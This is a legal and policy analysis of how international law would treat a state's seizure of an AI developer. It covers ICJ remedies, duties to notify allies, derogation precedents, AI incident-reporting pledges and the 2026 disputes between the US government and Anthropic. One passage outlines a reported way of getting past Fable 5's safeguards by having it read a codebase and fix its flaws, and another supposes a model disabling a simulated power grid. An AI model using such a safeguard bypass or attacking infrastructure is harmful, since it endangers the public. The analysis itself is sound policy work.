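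The Yukos and Devas shareholders have looked for assets in other countries, but a state that wins at the ICJ cannot easily do the same, because no equivalent of the ICSID and New York conventions covers ICJ judgments. An investor whose government has won there still depends on that government to obtain the money.

Interim orders are faster, since the court can issue them within weeks. A home government could ask it to block the sale of a seized company, as Switzerland did without success in 1957, or the transfer of the company's models to a competitor. The ICJ confirmed in 2001 that such orders are legally binding, in a case about Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom Arizona executed in 1999 on the day the court ordered a delay. Members of Congress who opposed a seizure might cite an order, but it could not physically stop the government.

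Unlike an investor, a state that wins its claim may suspend some of its own obligations towards the losing state, in proportion to the injury, until that state complies. Japan could, for example, withhold treaty benefits from American companies. It would have to weigh this against its reliance on American troops and the American market. A government in that position may prefer a quiet payment to its investor over a public judgment that the seizure was a pretext.

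## Duties to tell allies and international bodies

A foreign government can protest against a seizure or prepare a claim only after it learns about it. The public takeover of a large AI developer would be in the news within hours, but quieter measures might not be. The Dutch order over Nexperia stayed secret for twelve days, and a government that forced a developer to hand over a model could hide this for much longer. Even if the takeover is public, the reason may be classified.

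A state could owe other governments two reports. A report of the seizure would set out what the state has taken, under which law and for how long, so that investors' home states could act for them. A report of the finding would describe the danger the state cites to justify the seizure, such as a test in which a model disabled a simulated power grid. Other governments would want the second report because their own power grids may be exposed and because they may have evidence that contradicts the finding.

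A government that believed a model was dangerous would have good reason to warn its allies, even without a duty to do so. If it seized the developer for that reason but told no ally what the model could do, its allies could reasonably doubt that it believed the model was dangerous.

### What existing law requires

Several treaties and decisions require states to report emergency or security measures. Governments wrote all of them with other situations in mind.

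| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | If the state stays silent | Would seizing an AI developer trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 4(3) | Suspending covenant rights in a public emergency | Immediately | All other parties, through the UN Secretary-General | Criticism from the Human Rights Committee | Only if the state also suspended rights such as free expression |
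| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15(3) | Suspending convention rights in a war or public emergency | None stated | Secretary General of the Council of Europe | The state usually cannot rely on the suspension in court | Only if the state thought it had to suspend the right to property |
| GATT decision of 1982 | Trade measures under the security exception | None | GATT members | None | No, unless an export ban came with it |
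| General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), Article XIV *bis* | Security measures affecting trade in services | None | WTO services council | None in practice | Only if foreigners controlled the developer |
| OECD decision on national treatment (1991) | Treating foreign-controlled companies worse than domestic ones | 60 days | OECD | Questions from other members | Only if foreigners controlled the developer |
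| Japan–South Korea investment treaty (2002) | Security measures that depart from the treaty | Before the measure or as soon as possible afterwards | The other government | Not stated | Yes, if it harmed the other country's investors in breach of the treaty |
| EU investment screening regulation (2019) | Screening a foreign investment | As soon as possible | European Commission and other member states | Possible legal action by the Commission | No |

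The United States could probably seize an American developer without having to formally notify any other government. It is not a party to the European Convention, and its investment treaties do not require it to announce security measures. The trade and OECD rules would not apply to a company that Americans control, as long as the government did not interfere with exports.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds the United States, but it contains no right to property. A state sends a derogation notice under Article 4 when it suspends, or derogates from, certain rights in the covenant. An American government that seized the developer would have such rights to suspend only if it also, for example, censored the developer's publications or detained its staff. Even then, it would probably argue that the covenant's ordinary limits on those rights allowed its actions. The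 United States has never sent a derogation notice under the covenant, even after the attacks of September 2001.

A European government that took over an AI developer would be interfering with the right to property, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. But the convention lets a state take property in the public interest, subject to conditions, so the government would seldom need to suspend the right. It could defend the seizure as an ordinary expropriation without sending the notice that a suspension requires.

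The 1982 GATT decision followed the Falklands War, when the European Community, Canada and Australia banned imports from Argentina on security grounds. Argentina complained, and GATT members agreed that states should report such measures "to the fullest extent possible". They set no deadline, and a state may withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its security. The 1994 GATS has a similar rule for services. The agreement covers services that a foreign company provides through a local subsidiary, so the rule could apply if a government seized a foreign AI developer's local subsidiary.

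Japan's treaties come closest to what a home government would need. Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo (2023), in *Legal opinion on general exceptions and security exceptions in investment agreements*, found that most Japanese investment agreements require a state to notify the other party when it relies on the exceptions. The treaty with South Korea requires the notice to give the sector, the treaty obligation affected, the legal authority for the measure, a short description of the measure, and its purpose. The same article of that treaty forbids a state from using a security measure "as a means of avoiding its obligations", which is close to a ban on pretexts.

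The treaty between Japan and Cambodia is weaker because it only requires the state to make a "reasonable effort" to send a description. No tribunal is publicly known to have decided what happens if a state breaks one of these notice clauses. A Korean investor could argue that Japan cannot rely on an exception it never gave notice of, but the applicable treaty does not expressly make notice a condition.

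Some US treaties give governments a way to ask each other questions. Under the friendship treaties with Japan and Germany, each side must consider the other's complaints and give it a chance to consult. The 2012 US model investment treaty goes somewhat further by requiring each state to answer the other's questions about measures that affect the treaty. But the model's security clause would let a state withhold sensitive information, and a government can use these procedures only if it already knows what to ask about.

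European Union member states share information about the foreign investments they are screening so that other members and the Commission can comment, normally within 35 days. This covers investors who want to buy a company and would not apply when a state seizes one. The EU's founding treaties contain a more useful rule, which requires member states to consult each other about emergency measures they take in wartime, serious unrest or grave international tension if these could disturb the single market. The Commission or another member state that believes a government is misusing its security powers can go straight to the EU's Court of Justice, which rules in private.

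That procedure answers one of the main objections to letting courts review security decisions, because judges can examine secret evidence without publishing it. The Commission used it in 1994, after Greece imposed an embargo on Macedonia in a dispute over that country's name. The court refused to suspend the embargo, and one of its advisers recommended dismissing the case because judges were badly placed to assess a state's fears about its security. Greece lifted the embargo in 1995 after an agreement with Macedonia, and the court never decided the case.

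### Late, vague and missing derogation notices

Derogation notices have the longest record, and they show how governments report an emergency when they have to do so in writing. The European Court of Human Rights has been lenient about timing. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), its first case, it accepted a notice that Ireland sent twelve days after it began detaining suspected IRA members without trial.

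Greece's military government did worse after its coup of April 1967. It told the Council of Europe within two weeks that it was suspending rights but took more than four months to give its reasons. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they went to the court, heard witnesses and concluded in 1969 that Greece had not informed the Council properly. It also rejected the government's claim that it had saved the country from a communist takeover, and found no emergency of the kind the convention requires for suspending rights. Greece left the Council in December 1969 to avoid suspension.

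The Greek case is perhaps the clearest example of an international body rejecting a security pretext because other governments challenged it. The four governments that sued had little to gain for themselves. But the colonels stayed in power until 1974. The notice also mattered less than the willingness of other states to sue, which they could have done without it.

A notice can also limit the state that sends it. In the 1990s Turkey told the Council that it was suspending rights in its south-eastern provinces, where it was fighting Kurdish militants. When it applied the same powers to members of parliament arrested in Ankara, the European court held in *Sakık v. Turkey* (1997) that the suspension did not apply there. Governments can avoid this by describing their measures as broadly as possible.

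The UN system has had more trouble with missing notices. In 2001 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant, said it had sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while examining a state's regular report. It asked states for full information about their measures and a clear explanation of the reasons. In April 2020 it complained that several governments had restricted rights because of COVID-19 without giving notice. Ten of the 47 states then in the Council of Europe sent the Council a notice about the pandemic. Serbia's came three weeks after it declared an emergency and did not name the rights concerned.

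These governments have faced few consequences for not giving notice. The Human Rights Committee decided in an early case against Uruguay that a state's right to suspend the covenant may not depend on formal notice. Many governments also believed in good faith that they didn't need to suspend anything, because the treaties allow restrictions to protect public health.

Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss used data on emergencies from 1976 to 2007 to study which governments derogate. In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), they found that notices come mainly from countries where voters and courts can constrain the government. These governments send notices partly to reassure people at home that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A leader who controls the courts has less need to do this, so the duty to notify works best on the governments least likely to invent an emergency.

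### Turkey's notice of July 2016

Turkey notified the Council of Europe on 21 July 2016, six days after the failed coup and one day after declaring a state of emergency. The notice was prompt, but Turkey said only that its measures "may involve derogation" from the European Convention on Human Rights. Its notice to the United Nations listed 13 articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights noted that the notice to the Council named no articles, but accepted it because nobody in the case had objected to its form.

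Two days after the notice, the first emergency decree closed more than 1,000 private schools and 1,200 foundations and associations and transferred their property to the state. Turkey sent the Council translations of its decrees, so the Council knew about the measures early. In October 2016 its Commissioner for Human Rights, Nils Muižnieks, criticised the government for closing private bodies by decree and transferring their assets without a court decision. That December the Venice Commission, which advises the Council on constitutional law, concluded that the government had gone beyond what Turkish and international law allowed, partly because many measures were permanent.

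Thorbjørn Jagland, the Council's Secretary General, pressed Turkey to give those affected a remedy. In January 2017 the government set up a commission to review dismissals and closures. The commission eventually received about 127,000 applications, nearly all from dismissed public employees. It could also reopen schools, associations and media companies that a decree had closed. But it had no power over businesses that the state had placed under trustees, and by then the state deposit insurance fund was running hundreds of them, including Koza İpek. Their owners had to rely on the ordinary courts.

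The new commission also helped Turkey at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In June 2017 the court dismissed a complaint by Gökhan Köksal, a sacked teacher, because he had to apply to the commission first. Thousands of similar complaints failed for the same reason. In April 2017 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had voted to put Turkey under formal monitoring again. This gave Turkey's critics a public forum but no power to return a company to its owners.

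Turkey's notice of derogation led other governments and officials to examine the country's actions, and they probably helped some people obtain a remedy. The notice did little for the owners of seized companies. Trustees had taken over Koza İpek under ordinary criminal procedure nine months before the notice, so the original seizure was never part of the emergency that Turkey reported. Turkey ended the derogation in August 2018 and kept Koza İpek. A government that seizes an AI developer under a standing law could likewise argue that it has nothing to report.

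### Commitments on AI

Most binding rules on AI incidents apply to companies. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Both laws assume that the company knows about the danger and the government needs to be told.

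A seizure would undermine that assumption, because government managers would be responsible for the reports. If the US government ran an American developer that still sold its models in Europe, the AI Office would have to rely on US government appointees to report incidents. The act does not apply to systems that serve only military or national security purposes, so it would not cover a model that the government withdrew for its own use.

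The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is closer to a duty between governments. President Emmanuel Macron promoted it, and nine states and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states included Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, but not the United States or China. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

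The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the more detailed passage, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information, including between governments, about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and other warning signs. They also agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline or penalty and names no recipient for the information. The French group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

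Two other promises in the Paris Call could help expose a false finding. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format, which outsiders could compare with a government's claim about a seized model. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, to raise concerns about systemic risks. An engineer who knew that a government had exaggerated a test might use such a channel, but the report would go to a government office, possibly in the same government.

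An earlier appeal by 22 political leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026), asked for more. It urged shared reporting of serious safety incidents and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The institution does not yet exist. If it did, a government that seized a developer over a dangerous capability would struggle to explain why it had not called a meeting, because it would presumably believe that the developer had crossed a capability threshold.

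UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar appeal on 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from each other. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

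The United States and China have agreed, at least in principle, to warn each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the idea before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the initials of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this statement and the Chinese one, which refers to AI incidents. Neither statement defines an incident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

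In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would share information about incidents, set common warning thresholds and prepare joint emergency plans. An article in the Cairo Review recommends that the United States lead a framework that includes China, to discuss release thresholds, dangerous uses and crisis communication. The article presents this as a way to reach governments before security officials on both sides decide that taking control of their own developers is the only safe option. A reliable warning system might therefore make some seizures seem less urgent, and so less likely.

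None of these commitments and proposals covers a state's takeover of a developer. They treat companies, models or misuse as the source of danger, and governments as the ones to warn. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI calls for its parties to share information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That could in principle include a government's seizure of a popular chatbot before an election, but the convention lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

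A duty to report incidents would still apply to some of the findings behind a seizure. If a model had broken into a power company, the government would have to report the incident whether or not it then took over the developer. A capability that officials discovered in a secret test, without any harm occurring, would be harder to fit into the current wording. The Paris Call's phrase "material precursor signals of serious harm" might cover it, but a signatory could as easily decide that it does not.

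### The nuclear accident convention

Governments have already agreed to warn each other about one technological danger, nuclear accidents. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactivity from abroad. That September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force the following month.

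The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state responsible for the facility or activity must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and exactly where. It must then add details such as the likely cause, the amount of material released and the weather. It may mark some information as confidential. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily.

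A similar agreement on AI could give governments a short list of facts to send, a central office to receive them and a way to protect sensitive details. The trigger for notification would be much harder to define. Engineers can measure a release of radioactivity and broadly agree on what counts as dangerous. Two competent laboratories might disagree about whether a model can disable a power grid, and the answer could change with a new version of the model or better prompting.

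The nuclear convention also benefits from outside detection. Radioactivity crosses borders, so a government that hides an accident risks embarrassment within days. But the convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and it does not always work. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source. In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test near Nyonoksa killed at least five people, and several Russian monitoring stations then stopped sending data.

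Other governments would soon notice the seizure of a large AI company, through its customers, staff and investors. They might never notice that the finding behind it was false, because nothing would happen whether or not the model was dangerous. A duty to report the finding would therefore give other states more information than a duty to report the seizure, but they would find it harder to check whether the government had complied.

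### What a notified ally could do

The best argument for requiring notice is that it records a government's reasons at the time. If Colombia had been required to tell the United States in 2016 why it was seizing Angel Seda's land, it would probably have cited its law on criminal property, and its late argument about national security would have looked much less convincing. A dated statement also makes it easier to compare a government's reasons with its later conduct, and the Yukos shareholders used that kind of comparison to discredit Russia's tax claims.

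Notice would also let an ally check the finding behind a takeover. Britain and several other countries have public institutes that test advanced models, and the Paris Call encourages them to cooperate. If the US government took over a developer because its model could attack power grids, it could let British experts repeat the test in a secure facility. An ally with close intelligence ties might see the classified report. It could not publish what it saw, but its refusal to support the takeover publicly would be informative.

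Without a duty to report, other governments may learn little about why a state has restricted an AI model. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because it believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, the government gave no evidence or details, while Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The restriction may well have been sensible, but outsiders could not tell. A duty to report findings would have required officials to give other governments at least an outline of the flaw, and those governments' experts could then have said whether they agreed with the US assessment.

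An ally that doubted the reasons for a seizure could complain in private, ask for consultations, demand compensation for its investors, or delay permits for the developer's data centres. A European government could stop its agencies from buying the seized company's services. The Netherlands has unusually strong leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, but it would be very reluctant to use that leverage against the United States. In the Nexperia dispute, China's export restrictions had a quick effect without depending on any formal notice.

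Countries that use a seized developer's models could also cut them off. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked in November whether her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign models in an emergency, and said that it should be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica. Macron argued at the same summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter markets. Governments could add a clause to their purchase contracts requiring a developer to tell its foreign public customers when a state takes control of it. That would be easier to agree on than a treaty, because a customer can insist on it without anyone's permission, but the state taking control might order the company to keep quiet.

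### Objections to a duty to notify

Governments would object first to the loss of secrecy. A warning about how a model attacks power grids could help others attack them, and advance notice of a seizure could leak to the developer's owners. These are good reasons to delay a notice and keep technical details out of it, but they do not justify saying nothing. A confidential message sent within two or three days after the takeover would reveal little about the method of attack and arrive too late for the owners to use.

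The effect on rivals is harder to deal with. If Washington told Beijing that it had taken over a developer because its newest model was exceptionally dangerous, Chinese officials might conclude that the United States had acquired an exceptionally powerful weapon. They could respond by taking control of their own developers or trying to steal the model. But silence could alarm them as much, because they would notice the takeover anyway and might assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, because a misunderstanding could have been worse than the embarrassment of disclosure.

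Complying with a duty to notify can also harm a state. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it, and within days other countries banned travellers from southern Africa. If a government reported a dangerous AI model, other countries might block all of the company's products. That risk gives even an honest government a reason to understate the danger, which would make its notices less useful.

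Allies may also approve of the seizure because they share the host state's fear of the model, hope for access to it, or think an American government is a safer owner than a particular chief executive. Governments that depend on American intelligence and troops would hesitate to question a finding even if they disapproved. Notifying only allies could therefore make a pretext more credible, because the government could tell its courts and voters that it had consulted its allies and none had objected.

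Sending the notice to a wider group would reduce that risk but make governments more cautious about what they wrote. One compromise would be to send the details confidentially to a few allies and publish a short statement containing the information that Japan's treaty with South Korea already requires. The public statement would protect investors from other countries, including those whose governments are on poor terms with the host state.

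The lack of a penalty is the most serious weakness, because a government that lies about its reasons for a seizure can also lie in a notice or fail to send one. Neither the human rights treaties nor the nuclear convention offers a good solution. Investment treaties could make prompt notice a condition of using the security exception, so that a state that stayed silent could not rely on it. The Riverside tribunal moved in this direction when it asked whether Nicaragua had invoked the exception in due time. States could write the condition into new treaties, but the United States would probably refuse, since it argued in the Seda case that arbitrators may not review a state's use of the exception.

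## The United States and its AI developers: who could claim

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American companies, so the United States is the host state in the most important possible cases. In 2026 its government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model, excluded the company from defence work and forced its two newest models offline for almost three weeks. It did not take over the company, and foreign shareholders would have had weak treaty claims over what it did. They would have a much stronger claim over a seizure, but most of the known foreign investment comes from countries whose investors have no right to take the United States to arbitration.

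### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said that he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to believe both threats at once, because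 a government would not normally force its armed forces to depend on a supplier that it expected to sabotage them.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He did not use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon issued the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, one of which sends challenges straight to an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

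The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Much like the Yukos tribunals, she compared the stated danger with what officials did. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the contract: "I think we are very close here". By April officials were discussing how the government could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

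Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic, and called its security argument an "empty invocation". She also found no sign that officials had considered less intrusive measures, which the law required them to do. An arbitrator applying the self-judging clause in recent American treaties could not have asked whether they had, so in this respect American law gave Anthropic more protection than those treaties give a foreign investor.

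The Washington court reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it from performing national security functions, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

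Much of the disagreement between the two judges in the majority and the dissenter was about the 2018 law behind this case. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a computer industry association, explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does, not why. Under that reading, a company that openly enforces limits on its product can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deception by hostile actors, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

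Lin's ruling is still in effect, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work but cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on dealing with the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (20 November), Morse (2026) expected them to agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

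The split resembles the one between the two tribunals in the Devas dispute, and it would probably help the government in a treaty case. Arbitrators who ask only whether a measure is plausibly linked to security would struggle to find otherwise after two American appeals judges had called the fear reasonable. Lin's findings would carry more weight with arbitrators who ask whether the government was honest.

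### The restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately verify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was an export control, a restriction on supplying sensitive goods or technology to foreigners.

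The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a method of getting past the model's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without this method. This is the company's own account, and it had an obvious interest in minimising the problem.

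The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The episode shows that a government can obtain commitments from a leading developer without seizing anything, in this case in less than three weeks and under a power meant for controlling exports.

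### Public equity and nationalisation

The American government has also begun to take ownership stakes and special rights in companies it considers strategic. In August 2025 it acquired about a tenth of Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised the company. Two months earlier it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share has almost no economic value, but it lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters.

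Proposals for AI developers are less specific. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by about 2027 or 2028. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth of AI. Such a fund could buy shares at market prices, which would give foreign investors no grounds for complaint. It could also receive new shares that the government had pressed companies to issue for free.

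### Which measures come close to expropriation

The threat to use the Defense Production Act could not amount to an indirect expropriation, because it did not deprive Anthropic's shareholders of anything. If Hegseth had carried it out, Anthropic would have had to supply the government on terms it rejected, but it would have been paid for the service and kept its models and its other business.

The designation that the Washington court upheld is not close either. It costs Anthropic its defence contracts, but a company has no general right to sell to a government. Hegseth's wider ban came much closer. Taken literally, it would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic relied on both for computing power, without which it could not train or run its models. The company estimated that the measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of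 its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. That would have been a severe loss, but Anthropic would have had to show that it was heading for a near-total one.

The judge's injunction, issued 27 days after the ban, prevented most of the harm. It also removed most of the claim, because arbitrators look at what the investor lost rather than what the government hoped to do.

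The restriction on Fable 5 lasted 19 days and left Anthropic's older models on sale, so a tribunal would probably not call it an expropriation. A permanent order covering all of a developer's models would be more likely to count as one. Many of these developers' customers are abroad, and a developer that had to exclude every foreign customer and employee might lose most of its value, particularly if its American competitors did not face the same rule.

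An equity stake is harder to classify. If the government demanded new shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged company and paid nothing for them, each existing shareholder's holding would lose a tenth of its value, which falls far short of a substantial deprivation. If the government instead took a tenth of the shares that a foreign fund already held, title would pass to the state, and the fund could claim a direct expropriation of those shares. The economic loss is the same in both cases. A well-advised government would therefore ask for new shares, although investors could still claim that it had treated them unfairly.

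Hegseth's ban would have given a foreign shareholder the best claim for unfair treatment of any of the measures in 2026. Hegseth announced the ban on social media before the Pentagon had made the findings the law required, and Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. But American treaties tie fair treatment to the minimum standard in customary law, and all of them allow measures to protect security.

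### The main foreign shareholders

The largest outside shareholders in these companies are mostly American, including Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. The table lists the main known foreign investors. Private companies disclose few holdings, and these positions may have changed since the investors announced them. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so the xAI investors now own SpaceX shares.

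| Developer | Foreign shareholder | Home state | Size of holding | Treaty that lets the investor arbitrate | Security clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank | Japan | About 13%, by its own estimate in February 2026 | None; Japan itself can sue under the 1953 friendship treaty | "Necessary"; the ICJ can review it |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | MGX | United Arab Emirates | Not disclosed | None | None |
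| Anthropic, xAI | Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Not disclosed | None | None |
| xAI | Humain, Kingdom Holding | Saudi Arabia | Humain invested $3 billion | None | None |
| Anthropic | GIC, Temasek | Singapore | Not disclosed; GIC co-led the February 2026 funding round | Yes, the 2003 trade agreement | Self-judging |
| Anthropic | SK Telecom | South Korea | $100 million invested in 2023; probably under 1% now | Yes, the trade agreement in force since 2012 | Self-judging, with the footnote disputed in *Seda* |
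| Anthropic | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Canada | Not disclosed | None for new claims | Self-judging, in the trade agreement between the governments |
| xAI | Oman Investment Authority | Oman | Not disclosed | Yes, the trade agreement in force since 2009 | Self-judging |
| Mistral (France) | ASML | Netherlands | About 11% in 2025 | None; EU law bars it | None |
| Google DeepMind (Britain) | Alphabet | United States | 100% | None | None |

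Japan is the most important gap in arbitration treaty coverage. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is probably worth more than all the treaty-covered holdings in these companies combined. If the United States seized OpenAI, SoftBank would depend on the American courts or on a claim by the Japanese government.

The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have put large sums into American AI without any investment treaty with the United States. Their governments could instead apply pressure through oil, arms purchases and further investment in American data centres. Oman is an exception in the region because its trade agreement with the United States provides for investor arbitration. Its stake in xAI is probably among the smaller Gulf holdings.

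Canadian investors had the same right to sue the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but its successor, in force since July 2020, has no investor arbitration between the United States and Canada. Investors with older holdings had until 2023 to file claims under the old rules. Ontario Teachers' bought its Anthropic shares after NAFTA ended, so it never had this right.

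That leaves Singapore as the most promising home state. GIC manages the government's reserves and Temasek is a state-owned investment company, so the United States could object that the Singaporean state itself was the claimant. ICSID hears disputes between a state and nationals of another state, and tribunals have let state-owned companies bring claims only when they acted commercially. The funds would probably pass that test, since buying a minority stake in a private company is ordinary investing. The trade agreement also lets them use the UNCITRAL rules, which have no such limit.

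A Singaporean fund would also have a better chance than SK Telecom of getting past the security clause. The agreement with Singapore does not contain the footnote disputed in *Seda*, so a tribunal would probably review whether the United States had acted in good faith. Even so, a fund with many other American investments and whose government relies on American security cooperation might prefer to negotiate quietly.

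Treaties give investors little protection between rich countries, as the European developers show. The Dutch company ASML is the largest known foreign shareholder in Mistral, the leading French developer. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Achmea* (2018) that member states' treaties with each other could not send investment disputes to arbitrators outside the EU's court system. Most members agreed in 2020 to end those treaties. If France seized Mistral, ASML would have to rely on French courts and EU law. Mistral's American shareholders would have no right to arbitration either, because the only relevant treaty, signed in 1959, lets the US government, but not investors, sue France.

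Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, and the United States has no investment treaty with Britain. The EU's bar no longer applies to Britain, so Alphabet could in principle have held DeepMind through a company in a country that has a treaty with Britain. If Britain took over DeepMind today, Alphabet would depend on British courts and on the US government, a powerful ally.

### The American record in arbitration

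Investors, nearly all of them Canadian companies using NAFTA, have brought more than 20 known treaty cases against the United States. No tribunal is publicly known to have ordered it to pay compensation. American officials often cite this record in defence of investment treaties, and it might reasonably encourage a government considering a seizure.

Some investors lost on the merits. Methanex, a Canadian chemical company, challenged a Californian ban on a fuel additive, but in 2005 a tribunal held that the ban was a legitimate public health measure. In 2009 another tribunal rejected Glamis Gold's claim over Californian rules that required it to refill its mining pits, because the project was still worth more than $20 million.

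The Loewen case is more worrying for investors. A Mississippi jury ordered the Canadian funeral company to pay $500 million in a dispute with a local competitor, after a trial in which the competitor's lawyers repeatedly appealed to prejudice against foreigners. In 2003 the arbitrators called the trial "a disgrace" but dismissed Loewen's claim. The company had settled without exhausting its appeals, and it had reorganised as an American company during the arbitration, so it was no longer a foreign investor.

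The largest claim concerned the Keystone XL oil pipeline. TC Energy, its Canadian developer, sought $15 billion after President Biden cancelled the permit in January 2021. A tribunal dismissed the case by a majority in 2024, holding that the transitional rules covered only breaches before NAFTA ended in July 2020. The company had brought a similar claim in 2016 but withdrew it after President Trump approved the pipeline.

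None of these cases involved the government taking over a company and refusing to pay, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if it did. In the closest precedent, the Norwegian shipowners' case of 1922, the United States lost. But the record does show that the US government defends itself well, and that its treaties give it many ways to win before a tribunal considers its motives.

### What the Fifth Amendment already guarantees

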